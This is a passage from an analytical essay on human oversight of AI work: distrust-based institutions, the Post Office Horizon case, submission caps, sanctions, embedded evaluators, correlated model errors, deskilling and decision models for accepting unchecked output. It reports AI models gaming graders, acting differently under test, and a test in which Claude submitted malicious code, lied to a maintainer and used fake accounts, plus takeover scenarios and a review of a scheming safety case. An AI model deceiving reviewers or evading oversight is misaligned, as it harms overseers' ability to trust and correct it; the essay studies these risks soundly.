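Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of Green's case and asks how to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail. Some overseers take part in the decision, like a doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Others, such as auditors and appeal boards, can only correct the decision afterwards. Both kinds may lack competence or have bad incentives. For instance, an auditor who wants to be hired again may go easy on the client.

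Democracies have long faced similar problems with officials, and they respond with elections, courts and divided powers. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust democratic government partly because it has distrust built into it. Laux derives six principles for AI from this idea:

- Institutions should justify their oversight, including with tests of how well overseers perform.
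- Auditors should rotate.
- Groups should make decisions where possible.
- No single oversight body should have too much power.
- People whom a decision harms should be able to complain or sue.
- The public should be able to see how the oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux expects every principle to improve incentives but is less sure about competence. Rotation may even reduce it, because auditors need time to learn a system. He also doubts that the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches makes overseers more competent, since two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgments. He suggests adding a third. But if both people have to agree before anyone acts, the rule can still reduce false matches, even when neither person's judgment improves.

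These principles suit overseers who could check the work but have reasons not to. They help much less when nobody can check it. If a manager can't tell a good ten-year strategy from a bad one, an auditor who can't either adds a second approval but no evidence that the strategy is good. Laux recognizes part of this problem. An oversight body can count deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what a fair decision is, so a written justification can create a false impression of certainty.

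His argument rests on political theory rather than trials of the six principles. In March 2026 Gaube and colleagues, including Laux, wrote that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. They warned that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

### Presuming that the machine is right

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court to show that the computer had been working properly. This was often a formality. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted the word of a store detective that a shop's till system had given no trouble. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal, partly because it accepted that most computer errors are either obvious or come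 from wrong data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, and it sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in the branches were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, many of them based on Horizon's figures. A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that would have shown a fault.

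Even a very reliable system can produce weak evidence of guilt. Suppose 12,000 branches close their accounts every month and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If staff also steal money in 14 cases a year, half of the people under suspicion are innocent, although the software gets 99.99% of the accounts right.

In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had caused false shortfalls. The legal presumption that computers work correctly was only partly to blame for the convictions based on Horizon data. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate and to disclose what it knew. But a prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon was reliable would have had more reason to do both.

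Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024, but left out cases that the Department for Work and Pensions had brought. The department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Critics think the department is reviewing these cases far too slowly, as the headline suggests.

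Reform of the presumption that computers work correctly has also been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat records that software generates, and the presumption was still law when the call closed that April. Bringing back section 69 would not be enough, since a witness such as a store detective could satisfy it without being able to tell whether the software had a bug. Giving the defence access to the system's error logs would come closer to a real check, because the logs could show that the figures were wrong.

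### Rationing and refusing

Institutions that receive more work than they can check sometimes limit how much they accept. arXiv is a free archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and its moderators screen submissions. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

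Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September and a record at the time, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* in Times Higher Education. The cap affects only people who would otherwise have submitted three or more papers in a month. If 1,000 people had each planned to submit four, it would remove 2,000 papers, about 5% of the total, or fewer if co-authors submitted some of them instead. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month's figures can't show how many papers would have arrived without it.

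A cap on submissions can protect the moderators' time, so they can apply their existing check to more of what arrives. But even a fully effective cap would not distinguish good papers from bad ones. It would delay a productive researcher's third good paper and let through two worthless ones from someone else.

curl, an open-source program for transferring data that many devices and other programs depend on, had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. From 2019 the project paid people who found vulnerabilities. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) reports that about 20% of the submissions in 2025 were AI-generated and that only about 5% of all submissions were valid. At that rate, if three maintainers spend an hour each on every report, finding one real flaw takes about 60 hours.

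AI-generated reports can't account for the whole problem, because even if every one of them was worthless, only about 6% of the others were valid. Banning AI-generated reports would have left the maintainers with most of the bad ones, and they would have had to work out which reports AI had written. Instead, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop at the end of January 2026.

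curl did not stop accepting reports. It moved them to GitHub for a short time and then back to HackerOne, the platform that had handled them before, still without payment. By April 2026 Stenberg was saying that worthless AI reports had almost disappeared. The project was instead receiving a growing number of good reports, most of which people had prepared with AI, and these took up a great deal of the maintainers' time too.

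This would be expected if the payments had attracted careless submissions, but AI tools also improved over the same months, so ending the payments may not be the cause. The case is clearer evidence against distrusting all AI-assisted work. If curl had refused all AI-assisted reports when most of them were bad, it would later have lost many of its best reports. It could keep accepting them because maintainers can usually test a claimed flaw, although they were short of time to do so.

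### Making someone answer for the work

A penalty can make people check work that they would otherwise pass on unread. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Other American judges have since required lawyers to declare their use of AI.

Cao has a simple model of why penalties might work. An evaluator inspects an item when

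*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*

where *g* is how reliably the inspection separates two kinds of work (0 for not at all, 1 for perfectly), Δ*q* is how much is at stake in telling them apart, and *c* is the cost of inspecting one item. Cao applies this to work that draws on long human learning and work that doesn't, but the reasoning also fits right and wrong work. A fine raises the stakes. If *g* is zero, however, no fine is large enough to make the inspection worthwhile.

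For invented citations, *g* is close to 1, because a lawyer can look the case up. Suppose that checking a brief costs $600 of a lawyer's time, that one AI-written brief in ten contains an invented case, and that courts notice half of these. Skipping the check then carries a 5% risk of punishment, so checking saves money only if the penalty exceeds $12,000. A $5,000 fine would not be enough by itself, though the damage to the lawyer's reputation might be.

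Cao says that lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing them, but supports this with examples of court orders rather than data on what lawyers do. Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, cites a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin that listed 979 cases of AI hallucination in legal proceedings by 1 March 2026. Sanctions have therefore not ended the problem, but the count doesn't prove that they have failed, because more people now use AI to write briefs, more judges look for invented material, and nobody has counted the briefs that lawyers corrected before filing.

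Haber also notes that the AI Act is aimed at organisations that deploy AI systems and generally does not address the individual professional who uses a consumer chatbot. A court, by contrast, can hold that person responsible, because every brief has somebody's name on it.

People may skip even an easy check if there is no penalty for skipping it. Cao cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, which found fabricated citations in at least 50. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of these papers without noticing the fabrications. The reviewers could have looked up the references but evidently did not, though the 300 papers may not be typical of the conference.

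STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, makes authors answer for their papers by requiring a video for each one in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names.

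The video tests whether a person understands the paper, not whether the paper is correct. An author can clearly explain a proof that has a gap in it, and a machine-checked proof can be correct even if no author understands it. An author could also rehearse a script that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty has recommended something similar for hiring, with committees considering at most three of a candidate's recent works and testing how well the candidate understands them.

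Submissions roughly doubled despite the new rules. The two previous conferences drew about 800 each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. There is no evidence yet on whether the videos help reviewers find errors. Making authors' names public may matter more, because colleagues can now see who submitted nonsense. As with the lawyers, this gives people a reason to use whatever checks they have, but it doesn't help where no check exists.

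### Trusting a delegate

Sometimes work can be checked, but outsiders can't be allowed to check it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods because publication could help attackers. They told the US government before the announcement. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

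Outsiders have to decide whether to believe the reported discovery without seeing any of the mathematics. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, published by The Record, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. The agency had learned of it from the US government. Its confirmation is an independent check if its mathematicians worked through the argument themselves, but adds little if they relied on American assurances.

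The parties' actions are better evidence than their statements. AI companies have an interest in seeming powerful, but both also decided to switch their own systems to the newer standards sooner than planned, in the first half of 2027, which costs them money and effort. The US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch sooner as well. An organisation can follow this advice without being certain that the weaknesses are real, because the newer standards also protect against future quantum computers.

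The companies could allow a later check without revealing anything now by publishing a digital fingerprint of their findings, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Once it was safe to release the findings, anyone could confirm that they matched the fingerprint, and experts could examine the mathematics. Until then, checking is left to a few governments and companies.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies are more permanent delegates. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our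 first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can see evidence that outsiders otherwise could not, so the arrangement may restore a check the public had lost. But readers then have to judge the evaluators, and redactions make that harder. A blacked-out passage might hide a trade secret or the most worrying result in the report, and readers can't tell which. It would help if evaluators could always state publicly whether a redaction had affected their conclusions.

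The comparison with bank examiners also overstates these evaluators' authority, since examiners have legal powers and the evaluators depend on the companies' consent. Laux's worry about auditors who want repeat business applies even to an evaluator that takes no fee, because it may want to keep its access. Rotating evaluators could reduce that pressure, but few organisations have the necessary expertise, and METR already works with both companies. The agreements are too recent to show what would happen to an evaluator after a damaging report.

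Outsiders can sometimes find a serious gap in a company's safety argument without special access, if the company publishes its reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued in part that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing such harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees.

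The reviewers found that DeepMind had assumed this without showing it. Its evidence was a short paragraph about human employees, with no case studies or data. Barrett and colleagues gave two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how well oversight would stop deliberate sabotage, but they show that ordinary controls can let through a single change that does enormous damage, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

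The comparison with employees is also weak because AI works faster and produces more than employees do, and many copies of it can make the same mistakes. The reviewers could not assess how well DeepMind's overseers would cope with these differences, because the safety case did not adequately specify the oversight.

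## Which is more dangerous, accepting everything or rejecting everything

By the threshold given earlier, an overseer who can't check work should accept all of it if the good share exceeds *L* / (*B* + *L*), where *B* is the gain from a good item and *L* the loss from a bad one. People who think one default is generally more dangerous are mostly arguing about things this formula leaves out: whether anyone can undo a loss, whether many losses come at once, what happens to the overseer's skill, and who does the work she rejects.

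### Losses that nobody can undo

An overseer who rejects a piece of work loses the value it would have had. If she accepts bad work, the damage can go far beyond the task. She can also usually reverse a rejection later, but she may be unable to undo an acceptance.

The largest such loss under discussion is the loss of human control over AI. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, warned in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a takeover in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. He said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. These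 are one expert's judgments, and he gave no calculation that others could check.

Christiano's worry is relevant to deference because of how developers train models. Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that training rewards a model for getting a high score, not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If an overseer approves everything and that approval feeds into training, the overseer rewards the gaming too.

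*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less money and leverage to object with. This loss of influence could become effectively irreversible without any AI system seizing power.

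Both scenarios can have causes other than a failure to check. Kulveit and colleagues say that the drift can happen while every AI system follows its instructions, so an overseer could verify each output and still contribute to the drift. A takeover could also begin with a model whose work nobody had approved. Accepting every output probably makes both scenarios more likely, but rejecting a particular output might not prevent either.

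Most work can't cause a catastrophe. A bad translation of a hotel menu, for example, does little harm. Refusing work can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a hospital waits for better evidence. The strength of the argument from irreversibility therefore depends on the kind of work.

### Errors that pile up unseen

An accepted mistake stays in use, and other work comes to depend on it. If 2% of items contained mistakes of their own and each new item relied on five older ones, about 11% of new items would contain a mistake or rely on one, even before counting any mistakes the older items inherited.

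Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how deference could also make later errors harder to catch. A tired overseer approves an agent's plan quickly, and the developer treats the approval as a success and trains on it. The next version then produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, so overseers check even less. The paper presents this as a potential loop, not one observed from start to finish. The RLHF experiment described earlier supports one link, because training on approval made wrong answers more convincing.

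But accepted work at least produces results. A bank that refuses every loan never learns which applicants would have repaid. If it lends to everybody, it finds out, though it loses money on those who default. People who defer to AI can likewise correct their mistakes if the results arrive soon and somebody records them. They can't do so for a ten-year strategy, or for the losses that Kulveit and colleagues fear, which economic growth might hide for years.

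### Errors that happen together

A fault in a popular AI model can affect all its users at once, whereas a careless accountant harms only her own clients. Suppose 1,000 firms each rely on AI with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail in a typical year, and the others can take over their customers. If all the firms share one system with one fault, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail together.

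The average is ten failures a year in both cases. Sharing the system is worse only if 1,000 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times as much harm as ten. That is likely for banks or power companies but not for firms that use AI to write advertisements. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a related theoretical result from 2021, by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. If every decision-maker adopts the scoring rule that looks best to each of them, society can end up worse off than it would with independent evaluators who make more random errors.

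Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

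Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the harm.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may agree just because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank greatly and sometimes became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if every model makes the same mistake on it. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They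 conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

If ten models give the same wrong answer because the question is hard, they mislead an overseer as badly as ten copies of one model would. The reason they agree still affects what she should do instead of relying on them, because people may also get a hard question wrong.

Deliberate errors would be worse than shared ones, because a system could place them where they do the most damage. Suppose an overseer accepts 1,000 items, of which 20 are critical and the rest routine, and ten are bad. She gains 1 for each good item, loses 10 for each bad routine item and loses 1,000 for each bad critical item. If the bad items fall at random, she gains 692 on average. If all ten are critical, she loses 9,010, although the system is 99% accurate in both cases.

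Christiano says that AI systems can tell when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). As an example of a model working against human reviewers, he cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude submitted malicious code to a software project, then lied to the maintainer and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. The institute says that no harm resulted. The incident shows that a model can deceive a reviewer to get its work accepted. It doesn't show that models save their errors for critical work, but a good average record can't rule that out.

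### Losing the skill to stop deferring

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". If so, someone who has deferred for years may want to start checking and find she can't. Kulveit and colleagues expect skills to decline earlier, because people and firms stop investing in the ones they expect AI to replace.

Short experiments support part of this. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems to solve. Some people had an AI assistant, which the researchers later removed without warning. In one experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. People who had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints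 solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between these two groups may explain that gap.

The session lasted about 15 minutes and nobody lost money by giving up, so the result may reflect lost patience more than lost skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that there is little evidence on how long the effects last.

A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no lasting loss of skill. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors showed no significant change either. This casts doubt on the Polish colonoscopy result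 described earlier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds to that doubt by pointing out that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly in Poland.

But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also made no detectable difference to their performance while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

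None of these studies measured how well people check AI work. They also concern people who had help with a task, whereas according to the slogan, overseeing itself does the damage. An overseer who regularly redoes part of the work keeps practising. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

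Refusing all AI doesn't fully protect an overseer's skill either. She keeps her ability to do the job, but she never learns what kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

### What refusal costs

A woman whose cancer AI would have found doesn't know that a screening programme refused to use it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of about 463,000 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, but the MASAI trial described earlier was, and it found a similar gain.

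As in that trial, nobody can tell how many of the extra cancers would ever have caused harm. Still, the people harmed when an institution refuses to use AI are hard to identify, whereas a tumour that the AI missed may be visible on a named patient's scan. An institution that fears blame may therefore refuse too much.

Human judgment has errors too, and they change the threshold. The formula gives rejection a value of zero, but rejecting an AI's work often means that a person does the job instead. Suppose the person gets a share *H* right and costs *c* more per item. Accepting the AI's work is then better when

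*q* > *H* − *c* / (*B* + *L*)

where *q* is the share of the AI's work that is good. In the earlier example, *B* was 1, *L* was 10 and *q* was 90%, just below the threshold of 90.9%. If a person would get 88% right at an extra cost of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 83.5%, and the overseer should accept. High stakes no longer count against the AI in themselves, because a person's mistakes would be just as costly. This assumes that the AI's errors are no more harmful than a person's, which shared or deliberate errors could make false.

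Refusal may also give influence to less careful people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to competitors that give AI more control. Christiano hears developers reason the same way, saying "if I don't do this, someone else will", and fears a race to the bottom. But he concludes that development should slow down immediately.

Every competitor can argue that it should stop checking AI's work because the others might. If ten companies all act on this argument, all ten end up careless, even if they would all rather check. An agreement or a law could prevent this, but the most careful company would not prevent it by accepting AI's work unchecked. That company also gains little from keeping its lead if it must stop being careful to do so.

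### Is abstinence "certain defeat"?

Refusing AI could also leave human reviewers with more work than they can handle. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* calls abstaining from AI in peer review "a strategy for certain defeat", because AI makes papers easier to write while human reviewers can't review any more than before.

In the paper's model, reviewers have time to verify a share *v* of submissions and judge the rest by a noisy impression. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is

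1 / √(1 + (1 − *v*)²*n*)

where *n* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of true quality. If the two variances are equal, *n* is 1, and the correlation falls from 1 when reviewers verify everything to 0.89 when they verify half and 0.71 when they verify nothing. Scores remain informative even then, because the model assumes that reviewers' impressions are right on average. With nine times as much noise, the correlation at zero verification would be only 0.32.

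The "certain defeat" comes from a second part of the model, in which authors divide their effort between getting things right and looking good. They stop trying to get things right once (1 − *v*)*g* is at least *s*, where *g* is the reward for looking good when nobody checks and *s* is the reward for the first bit of real effort. Because (1 − *v*)*g* can never exceed *g*, authors keep doing some real work if *g* is smaller than *s*, however few papers the reviewers verify. Defeat is certain only if AI keeps raising *g*, which the paper assumes.

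Fixed capacity is also partly a choice. A conference can limit submissions, ask authors to name one main claim, or audit a random sample of accepted papers, all without AI. The paper recommends the last two. These measures might not keep up with submissions, which grew at arXiv and STOC despite their limits, but that would have to be shown with evidence and is not mathematically certain.

The paper doesn't recommend deferring to AI either. It argues that AI trained to imitate reviewers' scores would make things worse, by producing more verdicts without more verification. It proposes that AI do things like rerun an experiment's code with different random seeds, so that reviewers have evidence to inspect. This is a good argument against refusing tools that help people check, but it doesn't support accepting an AI's opinion of a paper.

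Experience with mammograms suggests that how much work AI saves depends on how people use it. Having two radiologists read each scan strains services during a global shortage of radiologists, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Roy, Sossavi and Molière find in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that using AI to sort scans by risk consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. But replacing the second radiologist with AI may just move the work to the people who settle disagreements between the two readings.

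### Which default lasts

Wholesale distrust of AI is hard for an organisation to maintain because one person can break a ban in private. There is evidence that AI use spreads quickly, but not that users come to defer to it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which the share of respondents who reported using AI for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The peer-review paper cites a 2024 analysis that found measurable signs of AI editing in reviews written after ChatGPT's release. Some of those reviewers may only have wanted help with their English, and not all of them were breaking a rule.

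Bans may commonly lead to covert deference, though this is conjecture. If they do, the result could be worse than open deference, because a manager who thinks a colleague wrote a report won't look for the mistakes that AI tends to make.

The claim that competition will force firms to stop checking is also a forecast. It seems most likely to come true where customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work and no law requires checks. Airlines compete hard on price but still pay for maintenance inspections, because regulators would ground them otherwise.

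A public failure can also lead people to reject a system. In October 2023, a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The authorities rejected only Cruise's system, not the whole technology, and its competitor Waymo kept its cars on the road and expanded. The Post Office scandal changed less than one might expect, since the presumption that computers work correctly remained for years afterward.

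*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) for including only feedback that reinforces disempowerment and leaving out protest, political organisation and conflict. The criticism is partly fair, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss resistance and argues that it can backfire. For example, if the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, citizens become dependent on the state. Jedlička's historical parallels make a backlash plausible, but they can't show that it would come in time. People might also direct it at the wrong party. Christiano warns that an AI system resisting a shutdown could confuse the public about whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

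Deference is probably harder to reverse than refusal once it has lasted long enough for skilled people to retire. An organisation that refuses AI can start using it within days, but one that has lost its experts may need years to train new ones. Before the experts retire, one scandal might end the deference. This too is conjecture, because the experiments on skill cover minutes or months, not whole careers.

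### Breast screening with later results

The numbers in this case and the next two are invented to show what the decision depends on. Suppose an AI system picks the 10,000 mammograms it rates least likely to show cancer, and a screening programme must decide whether to clear these women without a radiologist's reading. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of all screening mammograms show no cancer. Suppose three of the 10,000 women have cancer, each reading costs $10, and the programme counts a missed cancer as an $80,000 loss, though any such figure is crude.

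Clearing all the women saves $100,000 in readings and misses three cancers, which counts as a loss of $240,000, or $80,000 each. Radiologists would miss some of these cancers too, so only those they would have found count as an added loss. If they would have found one, the added loss is $80,000 and the programme should accept. If they would have found two, it is $160,000 and the programme should refuse. The right choice depends on how many of the missed cancers radiologists would have found, even when the AI's accuracy is the same.

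Later diagnoses will show roughly how many of the cleared women had cancer. To learn how many of those cancers radiologists would have found, the programme has to let them read a random sample of the same kind of scan. At a rate of one or two cancers per 10,000 scans, radiologists would have to read about 200,000 scans to find 20 to 40 cancers.

Real proposals often give the AI less authority than this. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two arrangements in which the AI replaces the second reader for some scans, but a person still reads every scan. One cut the reading workload by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening found. The other cut it by 44% and missed one.

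### A software change that can be undone

Suppose a coding agent proposes changes to an online shop, and nobody makes the changes the owner rejects. A good change gains $100, and a bad one costs $200, including the time to notice and undo it. If 90% of the changes are good, accepting everything gains an average of $70 per change. Accepting everything is worthwhile as long as more than two-thirds of the changes are good.

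Suppose that a few bad changes each do $50,000 of damage that nobody can undo, for example by leaking customers' card numbers. Accepting everything still gains about $20 per change if these are 1% of the bad changes, but loses about $30 if they are 2%. Accepting everything becomes more dangerous than rejecting everything once they exceed 1.4% of bad changes, or about one in 700 of all changes, even though 90% of all changes are still good.

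The owner can influence this quantity even if they can't read code, for instance by keeping the agent away from the card numbers. But a problem "can be undone" only if somebody will notice it in time.

### AI-written research on making AI safe

Suppose an AI system has written a method for controlling its company's next, more powerful model, and nobody at the company can tell whether the method works. Companies may have to decide whether to use such a method. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders will help for only the next few generations of models, and that no current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

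Suppose the company will train the new model only if it accepts the method, so rejection keeps things as they are. Suppose also that training gains 1 if the method is sound and loses 100 if it isn't. The company should then accept only if it is more than 99% sure the method is sound.

If the company is going to train the model anyway, rejecting the method doesn't avoid the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% without the method and 4% with a sound one. An unsound method raises the chance, because it makes people overconfident. The company should now accept if the expected reduction in risk is greater than the expected increase:

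| If the company rejects the method | Effect of an unsound method | Confidence needed to accept | Decision at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not train the model | Loses 100, against a gain of 1 for a sound method | 99% | Reject |
| It trains anyway, with a 10% risk | Raises the risk to 13% | 33% | Accept |
| It trains anyway, with a 10% risk | Raises the risk to 40% | 83% | Reject |

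The answer depends on whether the company would train the model regardless and how much danger false confidence adds. The company controls the first factor, unless it expects a competitor to build a similar model anyway. Christiano's proposal to stop training bigger models until better safeguards exist would put companies in the first row.

The 80% would be little more than a guess. In the *TASTE* study, experienced researchers barely agreed about which safety proposals were better until they had discussed them. A record of past successes might not help either, since the method has to work on a model more powerful than any before it, and the system that wrote the research might have reasons to mislead its readers. One expert might say 40% and another 95%. In the second row both would accept, and in the third they would disagree. In the first both would reject, so a company that can still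 choose not to train the model doesn't need to settle which expert is right.

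## Ways to keep trust in line with accuracy

An overseer who has to accept or reject work she can't fully check needs a good estimate of how often that kind of work is right. Several methods can improve her estimate or measure how well she tells good work from bad, and others limit the damage when she is wrong.

### What calibrated trust requires

In their 2004 review, Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If an AI system finds the right precedent for nine legal questions out of ten, a lawyer who expects it to find about nine is well calibrated. One who expects it to be right every time trusts it too much, and one who expects six out of ten trusts it too little.

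Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose one translation system gets 99% of sentences right and another gets 80%. A manager who expects 90% from the first and 88% from the second has poor resolution, because a large difference in accuracy barely changes her trust.

Specificity is how closely a person's trust follows differences between a system's functions and changes in the system over time. A programmer whose trust has high functional specificity might rely on a coding agent for bug fixes but not for redesigns. A radiologist whose trust has high temporal specificity would trust her AI tool less as soon as a software update made it worse.

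Matching average trust to average accuracy does not prevent verification collapse. Suppose 90 of 100 items are good, and an overseer accepts 90 items at random. Her acceptance rate equals the AI's accuracy, but on average she accepts 81 of the 90 good items and nine of the ten bad ones. She is in verification collapse because she accepts 90% of each.

People who tend to be suspicious aren't necessarily good at checking either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, under one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. But in the greenhouse gas experiment described earlier, the sceptics caught more errors.

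### Seeded errors

Seeding errors directly tests whether an overseer catches mistakes, because the tester knows the right answers. The tester alters some items in a set of already verified work and mixes them with the rest. The share of altered items that the overseer accepts is her false acceptance rate for that kind of error. The tester also has to count the good items the overseer rejects, since rejecting everything would catch every error.

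In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so they were only 1.6 times as likely to approve a correct rating as a wrong one. They caught 55% of errors of four points, but 29% of errors of two points. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

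Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend combining the two rates into one number from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(share of bad work rejected) − *z*(share of good work rejected)

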